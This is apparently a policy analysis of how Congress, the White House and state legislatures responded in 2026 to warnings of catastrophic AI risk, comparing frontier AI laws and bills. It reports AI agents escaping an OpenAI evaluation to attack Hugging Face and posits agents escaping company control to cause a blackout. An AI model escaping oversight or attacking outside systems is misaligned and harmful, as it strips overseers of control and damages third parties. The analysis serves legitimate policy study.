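Over the summer, AI agents had repeatedly broken out of test environments and attacked outside systems, most prominently at Hugging Face. On Tuesday, September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic after four months and gave up his shares in the company. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his post on X, in which he wrote that AI's own builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030. Coxon denied that this was a marketing stunt. He said that many executives chose sensible-sounding words for the press and admitted their fear in private.

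Two researchers still at Anthropic backed him that night. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads research on supervising very capable systems, added that more senior employees were generally more worried.

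The posts are good evidence of what some people at Anthropic believe, but much weaker evidence that they are right. VandeHei and Allen thought the warnings were too vague to validate, but that dismissing people who see models before the public does would be reckless. Critics again accused the companies of hype. That charge fits Coxon badly, because he had given up his shares, and The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* describes the warning as a possible complication for Anthropic's plan to go public. Hubinger's estimate is high even among experts. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, with no deadline.

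Coxon's request was less specific than his warning. *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he called for more coordination across the industry and said that companies should not settle safety questions among themselves. Neither position implies a particular bill, so members of Congress could cite him in support of whatever they already favored.

### Amodei's essay

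On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that made specific proposals (Amodei, 2026). It gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the start of the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei argued that a group of agents with greater abilities and equally bad aims could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

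This is a much smaller disaster than the one Coxon described. It would pass the $100 billion threshold that Saeri and colleagues used for a catastrophe, but people would survive it. Amodei's forecast also has a date, so legislators can check by September 2027 whether AI agents have become that capable. If they have not, his next warning will be harder to believe, even if the safeguards he asked for are part of the reason they fell short.

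Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
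3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He stressed that pacing did not mean halting training. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about controlling powerful ones, but he now believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The essay's title and aim came from the employees' July letter, "Pacing the Frontier."

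OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's owner, Elon Musk, said within hours that they agreed, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). Altman backed a voluntary slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). OpenAI also pushed for mandatory national safety requirements, Rozen reported for Reuters. But Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the danger.

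Some conservatives objected to Amodei himself. The Washington Free Beacon's editorial *Hey Dario* (2026), published two days after the essay, told him to "shut up and dribble" and suggested that he was the most annoying chief executive in the country.

### Trump's and Johnson's replies

House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, replied on Sunday, September 13. He told CNN that if Congress held an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", and that lawmakers should not panic. He wanted a "partnership" with the companies.

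On Monday, President Trump wrote on Truth Social that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX". The full post, linked in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), compares the warnings to the Russia investigation and Trump's two impeachments. Trump also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

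The question is fair, but it undermines another argument from Trump's side. His adviser David Sacks had accused Anthropic of wanting regulation because it would hurt smaller rivals. If the rules would ruin the companies asking for them, those companies cannot be seeking regulatory capture, and their request is a reason to take their executives more seriously.

On Tuesday, Johnson said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that companies could slow down if they wanted to. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he told reporters, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He added that Congress could not impose a moratorium because the country would lose its edge over China.

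The weakness in Johnson's case is that the companies are racing each other, so each has a reason not to slow down alone. In his favor, Anthropic had accepted outside evaluators without a law requiring it, and on September 28 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model because of safety concerns. These examples are better evidence that companies will take precautions than that they will slow down, because a company can hold back one faulty product and still develop the next at full speed.

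### The White House lunch

On September 29, Trump and Johnson hosted a lunch for technology executives at the White House. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI* that the guest list had 31 names. Trump sat between Huang and Musk. Amodei raised safety concerns at the lunch, according to another chief executive who was there. Altman stayed away, and OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman.

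Trump said afterward that he and the executives had signed a voluntary accord that included internal and external reviews of the technology. Kinnard (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *'We can't stifle it'* that no details were immediately available. The external reviews could resemble Amodei's embedded evaluators, or they could be occasional visits by a consultant the company chooses. Trump said that he saw "tremendous self-policing" and that the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation.

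He also said he would sign an order making "super intelligence" the official American term for AI, because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. If officials use that term for a chatbot that answers passport questions, campaigners' proposals to ban superintelligence will sound absurd to anyone who has learned the official meaning.

### Splits inside both parties

Members of the same party reacted very differently to the warnings. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) reported that by September 11, dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. The table combines that account with reports from Roll Call and eNCA.

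| Member | On the danger and its urgency | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Rep. Anna Paulina Luna, Republican | Wanted Congress to convene a special session on AI | No particular law |
| Rep. Nathaniel Moran, Republican | Saw risks to mitigate, but said "we need AI to flourish" | Careful lawmaking, including a "kill switch" bill with Lieu |
| Sen. Thom Tillis, Republican | Disputed Trump's word "hoax" | Industry rules first, some of which Congress could make law |
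| Sen. Josh Hawley, Republican | Said Congress could not delay much longer | Federal testing of advanced AI |
| Sen. Bernie Sanders, independent | Wanted to stop advanced development | A pause, and a ban on superintelligence |
| Rep. Ted Lieu, Democrat | Said people must be able to turn off AI that goes rogue | The "kill switch" bill and a select committee on AI |
| Rep. Hakeem Jeffries, Democrat | Said lawmakers needed to "act urgently" | Had not decided whether to back a select committee |
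| Anonymous senior Democrat | Thought Coxon was wrong | A select committee |

The Republicans disagreed mainly about whether Congress should legislate at all. Luna wanted the session that Johnson warned against, and Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of the party and the White House. The Democrats mostly agreed that Congress should act but disagreed about how far to go. Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, called the issue "so straightforward" compared with the national debt and said that everyone, including the industry, wanted regulation. But Sanders and Lieu would find it hard to write a bill together, and Zuckerberg and Huang did not sound as if they wanted rules.

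The anonymous Democrat, the party's most senior member on a committee, told Axios that people who made extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. Luna had responded to the same prediction by calling for a special session. One lawmaker's remark cannot show how common the Democrat's reaction was, and colleagues who shared it had little reason to say so while voters were worried. The Democrat still thought Congress needed to understand AI better, and liked the idea of a select committee because it would save the member's own staff from studying the subject.

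### Why Hawley and Blumenthal argued from incidents

On September 15, Axios published parts of a letter in which Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to have the government test advanced AI. In those parts, the senators relied on the summer's events, writing that groups of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about whether such systems could damage the country's digital infrastructure. They concluded that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

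This choice probably had several reasons. Senators have to decide whose estimate to believe when they read that AI might kill everyone, but OpenAI itself had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, which made it hard to dismiss as a hoax. The incident was also unusually good evidence for the bill's remedy, because the agents had escaped during one of OpenAI's own evaluations. Someone who thinks extinction is a fantasy could still conclude that companies should not be the only ones testing their models.

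Other Democrats had used the incident in the same way before Coxon resigned. Their August letter, *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), called it a dramatic example of the risks and argued that the federal government could not be passive. Hawley also opened an investigation, which the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* links to both Coxon's warning and the attack. He sent Altman 16 questions, according to the privacy association IAPP. Coxon's prediction seems to have created interest in an event that was already seven weeks old, and the event gave legislators something to investigate.

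The incidents also led to another, narrower bill, which Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced by October 1. It would make developers and operators liable when their agents hack someone (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Liability might make a company more careful about break-ins, but it could not compensate anyone for human extinction.

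### Which levels of agreement moved

The warnings made members of Congress speak more urgently about AI but had less effect on what they did. In early September hardly anyone expected Congress to deal with catastrophic risk before the elections. Within a week, Luna wanted a special session, Jeffries promised to make AI a priority, and the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, demanded a classified briefing for all senators. But several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on September 15, the day after Trump's post.

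More members also treated the risk as real, at least in public. The study of congressional statements in January had found only about 20 members who took AGI seriously, while in September dozens wanted a response to a warning about human extinction. The two counts used different methods, and a member can ask for safeguards against hacking without believing that AI will kill everyone. The president and the speaker, however, both rejected the extinction warning outright. Many officials had said nothing about extinction before September, so some of them may have already disagreed about it but only then had to say so.

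The most notable change on whether government must act came from outside Congress, where leading companies asked for rules or at least for help in coordinating. Trump and Johnson did not change their positions. Trump opposed new restrictions, but his administration had already used existing powers. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, and in August the government introduced a voluntary security review of advanced models. So the White House thought government should sometimes intervene, but it wanted to decide when without new instructions from Congress.

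Congress made almost no progress toward agreeing on a measure. New proposals appeared faster than members abandoned old ones, and Roll Call found that none had enough support to pass. Late in the month, Nix (2026) still found little agreement in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*. The phrase "kill switch" referred to two different plans. Lieu and Moran's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, while Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted the companies to control the switch.

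### The president and control of the floor

Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a presidential veto. Because Republicans controlled both, overriding Trump would have required many of them to vote against him. Tillis, who openly disputed the "hoax" claim, was retiring and would not face Republican primary voters again. That fits the idea that fear of Trump kept others quiet, but it is a single case.

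Republican leaders showed little urgency before Trump's post, so it cannot fully explain why Congress did not act. Solender reported on September 11 that they had given no sign of treating AI as urgent, and Johnson argued against an emergency session two days later. They may have been anticipating Trump's position, since his dislike of AI regulation was well known, or they may have agreed with him.

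The evidence is clearer that Johnson's control of the House agenda mattered. As speaker, he decides which bills get a vote. He planned a vote that same week on a narrow bill about data centers, so the House had time for a bill on AI. Members can force a vote if a majority signs a petition, but this takes longer than the four days the House had left.

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, was negotiating a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on September 10 that senators might introduce it the following week. Five days later there was still no published text, and Thune was unsure whether the bill would advance.

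The disagreement about measures hindered this bill. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so its sponsors needed support from both parties. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed a light-touch approach and did not want a weak federal standard to override state laws. The companies were divided too. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found that OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups worried that the result would let the industry regulate itself. Different Senate leaders might have helped only a little, since they would have had no finished bill to bring to a vote.

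### Four days and many committees

The House returned on September 14 with four working days left before a recess that would last until after the elections, which is rarely enough time to negotiate a complicated law. Kennedy planned to save time in the Senate by asking for unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill would be "impossible" before the elections and probably also in the session after them.

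The calendar explains why Congress passed no law in September better than it explains why Congress passed none over the previous year. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) on September 29, 2025, so the bill had been before the Commerce Committee for almost 12 months. Congress can also move quickly. In 2022 it passed its first major gun safety law in decades about a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Solender notes that crises now produce most cooperation between the parties, but the Hugging Face attack, though alarming, had killed nobody.

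Many Democrats also had a reason to wait. They expected to do well in November, and a bill they wrote in 2027 would need fewer concessions to Republicans. Representative Joe Morelle of New York said AI should be a top priority "in the next Congress". Waiting for a stronger law could be reasonable for someone who thought a catastrophe was years away, but it would seem dangerous to anyone who believed one could happen within months.

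Overlapping committees made agreement harder, because AI affects national security, energy, jobs and consumer protection, which different committees handle. Three of the leading bills would each give the main role to a different department: Energy in Hawley and Blumenthal's, Commerce in one by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, and Homeland Security in Lieu and Moran's. Hawley could hold a hearing on rogue agents because he chairs a Homeland Security subcommittee, but his testing bill was in Cruz's committee, and Cruz was working on a different bill.

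A select committee could bring these subjects together. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed one publicly, and Lieu privately. Some members disliked the idea because it might take power from their own committees, but most of Solender's sources thought it had wide support. Committee rivalry therefore looks more like a source of delay than the main obstacle. If Thune and Johnson had agreed on a bill, they could probably have settled which committee handled it.

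### The China argument

Johnson gave competition with China as his main reason for not acting, and Trump wrote that President Xi Jinping had promised to do nothing to hold AI back. Johnson and Trump used the China argument so prominently that it must have been at least a convenient defense, but it is harder to tell whether it changed anyone's mind. Johnson objected most strongly to a moratorium, which only Sanders wanted among the members in the table. Federal testing or a kill switch would delay American companies much less, so an official who cared only about the lead over China would have had reason to treat those bills differently.

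Some Democrats drew the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. In their August letter, the senators argued that the administration's unpredictable restrictions on American models gave customers more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models. On that view, clear rules would help the United States compete. Amodei, too, wrote that companies could pace development without giving up the American lead. People who wanted a law and people who did not shared a concern about China, so that concern explains Johnson's position better than it explains why Congress as a whole did not act.

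### Money from the industry

AI companies and investors spent money on the elections through super PACs, political action committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future, the largest network, favors light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and Greg Brockman was another of its biggest donors. A rival network, Public First, favors stronger safeguards and gets significant support from Anthropic.

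Members who supported regulation could reasonably have feared this money in September. In June, Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York State's frontier AI law, lost a Democratic primary for the House in which Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against him.

The details of the race make it less frightening. Public First spent about $15 million to help Bores, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent against him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district did not reject regulation. Bores may have lost because of the attacks or because voters liked Lasher more.

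Nobody has compared the members of Congress who benefited from AI money with similar members who did not, so the evidence that the money stopped a bill is circumstantial. Spending can work without defeating anyone if it makes members avoid a subject for fear of becoming the next target. But dozens of members spoke up in September despite the threat, and the industry was losing confidence in the strategy. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the super PACs were changing tactics in October because of a backlash in both parties. Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

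### What voters cared about

Polls had found that large majorities supported regulating AI, but politicians also need to know how much voters care. Someone can tell a pollster that companies should test their models and then vote entirely on the price of electricity. If few voters choose a candidate because of catastrophic risk, a member of Congress loses little by postponing the issue.

Voters did care about one part of AI, the data centers being built near their homes. The Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 71 percent opposed building them in their local area. Between January and early September, campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million on advertisements mentioning data centers, according to an NPR analysis in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). Johnson scheduled a data center bill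 but no bill on frontier models, which suggests that he had noticed voters' concern about data centers.

Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes these local disputes as a proxy for wider anxiety about what AI will do to jobs and daily life. That is plausible, but such anxiety is different from a fear of extinction. The evidence that loss of control was a low priority is therefore indirect. Politicians and advertisers probably would not have spent their time and money on data centers if they thought loss of control would win more votes.

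### The November elections

Democrats won control of Congress on November 3. AI mattered in the campaign, mostly through data centers. Chow (2026) concludes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to them helped shape key races. In South Carolina, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham, more than they spent on any other competitive race in the general election. Annie Andrews, who called Graham "Data Center Darline," defeated her.

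The results are weaker evidence about what voters think of AI regulation. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported in the closest races lost, whichever side of the regulation debate the super PAC was on. If voters had mainly been punishing opponents of regulation, Republicans backed by Public First should have done noticeably better than those backed by Leading the Future. A general swing toward the Democrats is a simpler explanation.

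Ballot measures give a clearer result because voters did not have to choose a party. Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 such measures. This is strong evidence that they opposed the buildings, but they could have done so because of noise, water or electricity bills without having heard of Coxon.

Tallies of the industry's success also need careful reading. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted 12 competitive races with a result by the next morning. Cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of them. Across the 12 races, they had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. But about two-thirds of the $250 million came from the cryptocurrency industry, including $64 million in an Ohio Senate race, so the total reflects that industry's spending more than AI's.

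Super PACs can improve their record by supporting candidates who are almost certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of the cryptocurrency network Fairshake, which backed winners in 86 of 93 races but in only ten of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats. A member of Congress who hears that a network wins 92 percent of its races should ask how many of those races were competitive.

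Starting in January 2027, the result will change some of the reasons for inaction. Johnson will no longer decide what the House votes on, and Democrats will no longer have a reason to wait for a better Congress. Trump can still veto a bill, and Democrats will have to choose between Sanders's ban and more modest proposals and persuade skeptics in their own party. A party that wins a chamber usually makes its senior committee members chairs, so the anonymous Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong may soon decide which AI bills get a hearing.

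## How catastrophic risk has been written into American laws and bills

Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois set thresholds for casualties, damage and model size, and list what companies above those thresholds must do. No American law on frontier AI requires anyone to decide whether AI could kill everyone. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Congress has passed none of the much stronger measures its members have proposed, while the White House has intervened using its existing powers.

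### The bill that Newsom vetoed

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It did not specify how many casualties counted as mass casualties.

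A developer would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. The most contested provision would have banned developers from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could have sued a developer that failed to take reasonable care. A company would therefore have had to judge how dangerous its model was, which experts disagree widely about, and perhaps defend that judgment in court.

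Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, though he wrote in his veto message that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He argued that cost and size are poor guides to a model's danger, and that the law could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for how people used a model and would have applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions. OpenAI, Meta and Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco in Congress, had opposed the bill, but the message does not show how much their opposition influenced him.

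Newsom's point about size was reasonable, but a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. He may have minded the threshold less once it triggered lighter duties.

### From liability to disclosure

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to study the subject. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, outside assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 based on it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that bills in other states had also shifted toward transparency and away from liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

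SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then to follow it. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. SB 53 does not ban the release of dangerous models and has no shutdown requirement. Before the final vote, legislators removed a requirement for outside audits.

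The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The amendments lowered the casualty threshold to 50, as in California, so more disasters would count, but removed the ban on risky releases. The table uses the amended version, which takes effect in January 2027.

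| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| Damage | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Model size | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
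| Who has the heaviest duties | Any developer of such a model | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duties | Safety plan, shutdown ability, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk | Published framework, reports on models and incidents | Published framework, reports on models and incidents |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
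| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of the three states' laws that requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). California had removed that requirement from its own bill.

Under California's and New York's laws, the harm must also come from a single incident. If criminals used a model to commit 100,000 separate frauds that cost victims $2 billion in total, each fraud would probably count as its own incident, and none would come near the threshold.

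### One blackout under three laws

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue spends $150 million on computation to train a model above the size threshold. While the company uses the model for its own software work, the model's agents escape the company's control and shut down a regional power company for four days. Twelve people die, 20 are seriously injured, and the damage totals $700 million.

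Under SB 1047, this would have been a critical harm because of the damage. If the company had failed to take reasonable care, the attorney general could have sued it for damages and a fine of up to $15 million, a tenth of the computing cost.

With 32 casualties and $700 million in damage, the same blackout falls below both of SB 53's thresholds for a catastrophe. The company still has to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, because people died after the company lost control of a model. The report is due within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are still in imminent danger. The state can fine the company up to $1 million per violation, but only for breaking a duty in the law, such as failing to report or ignoring its own published framework. Victims could still sue under ordinary liability law.

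New York's law would lead to nearly the same result, except that the company would have 72 hours to report to a new office in the state's financial regulator.

The blackout would count as a catastrophe in both states if it caused 19 more casualties, but the company would owe much the same report and face the same maximum fine. The threshold of 50 matters more before a disaster than after one, because it determines which dangers a company has to plan for, and a framework can comply without covering a blackout that would hurt 30 people.

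*Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident generally requires actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. The Hugging Face attack caused little harm of that kind, so OpenAI might not have had to report it to either state on that basis, even though warning signs like this could help prevent a catastrophe.

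### What the White House did without Congress

The Trump administration spent months dismissing concerns about AI's risks to national security and trying to override state safety laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a "remarkable shift" to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026.

In early June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, Roll Call reported. According to an October analysis in Lawfare, the government could have access to a model for up to 30 days before its release, and the order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

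Companies soon had reason to doubt the word "voluntary", because the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It did so after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find software flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The department lifted the controls within weeks.

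Export controls are an awkward tool for this purpose. They are meant to keep technology away from foreigners, and in this case they cut off Americans only because Anthropic could not verify its customers' nationality. A company that could might have kept selling the same model to Americans, even though an American criminal could use it to attack a hospital just as a foreign one could.

The White House's SI Force (the initials presumably stand for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI) also gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Congress has passed no law requiring such audits, so the main risk for a company that misses the deadline would be that the government might use its other powers against it.

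All these measures depend on one president's wishes. The next president could drop the reviews, and companies cannot easily predict which model will face controls next. The Information reported that by November the administration was refusing to release information about how the testing framework worked.

### Six bills in Congress

The next table compares six federal proposals in the order their sponsors announced them. It uses Representative Lori Trahan's autumn revision of the FRONTIER Act.

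| Bill | What triggers it | Who regulates | Power to block a model | Preemption of state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Training with more than 10^26 operations | Energy Department | Developers that refuse testing may not release | None |
| Lieu and Moran | Emergencies such as loss of control | Department of Homeland Security | Can order a slowdown or shutdown | None announced |
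| Sanders | Development of superintelligence | New Department of AI | Permanent ban | None announced |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Danger found in a frontier model | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Can block dangerous models | Stronger state laws survive |
| MONITOR Act | Plan to release an advanced model | New regulator in the Commerce Department | No release without approval | Stronger state laws survive |
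| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Internal use or release of an advanced model | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary can block release | Stronger state laws survive |

The bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced models and report to Congress on dangers such as loss of control. A company would have to take part before releasing a model, but would not need the department's approval to release it. Of the six, this bill best suits legislators who are unsure how large the danger is, because it would mainly produce information.

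A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down in an emergency, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. A developer without a working switch would face a fine of up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an order up to $20 million a day. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, would later decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers, so members of Congress could vote for the bill without first agreeing on its scope.

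In the imagined blackout, the department could order a shutdown on the first day, whereas California's law would only require a report. But a shutdown works only if someone notices the problem in time and the agents have not copied themselves to computers outside the company's control.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the AI industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It is the hardest of the six measures to support without believing in an extreme danger. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible might regard the ban as harmless, but would have little reason to create a new department for it.

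On December 3, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, under which licensed private organizations would conduct evaluations. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime and say it would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. In September, Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he had been hearing about an "existential threat to humankind for years". That month he also expressed interest in placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies.

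The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, goes further. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models even before the companies used them internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against other people. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research, which many advocates fear most.

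The draft's main weakness is its schedule. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after passage, which would be January 2029 if Congress passed the bill in July 2027. By then, someone like Jacob Coxon, who fears extinction before 2030, would think most of the remaining time had gone.

### How the FRONTIER Act would measure an acceptable risk

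The most detailed federal text is the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July. It defines catastrophic risk much as California does, as the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving someone help with a weapon that public information could not provide, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

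Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developers:

- Every developer that has trained a frontier model, or begun to, would report critical safety incidents and publish information about its models.
- A developer with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years would also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit.
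- A developer with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether its precautions were good enough.

Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development or use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only if the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the same grounds. The bill would have given the government a new power, but it would probably also have made it harder to repeat June's improvised use of export controls.

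Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), precautions would be acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. That standard again raises the problem of choosing a probability. Suppose a model offers $40 billion in benefits and might help someone kill 10 million people. Valuing each death at $13 million, a 1-in-10,000 chance of that outcome is an expected loss of $13 billion, and the model passes. At 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $130 billion, and it fails. Experts' estimates differ by far more than a factor of ten, so two honest verifiers could easily reach opposite verdicts. A company that can choose its verifier has a reason to look for the more optimistic one, although the bill would require verifiers to show independence from the industry.

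Newsom's worry about small models also applies to the July text, which would let the regulator raise the size threshold but not lower it. As developers train models more efficiently, a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations might become as dangerous as the models the bill covers, and the regulator would have to ask Congress for a new law to cover it.

The bill is stricter than the state laws in one respect. It counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt. If this rule had been in force, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack.

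### What happened to preemption

The main dispute over the FRONTIER Act's predecessor was about state laws. In June, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues released that bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have stopped states from enforcing laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Bullock called it the best federal framework on frontier AI safety so far, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

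The July bill was narrower because it would have blocked new state duties on developers only in the areas it covered itself, such as transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still have protected children or regulated how businesses use AI. But Trahan's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targeted.

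By December, none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared would override stronger state laws, which they call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, had asked the Senate for this approach, with federal rules as a minimum that states could exceed.

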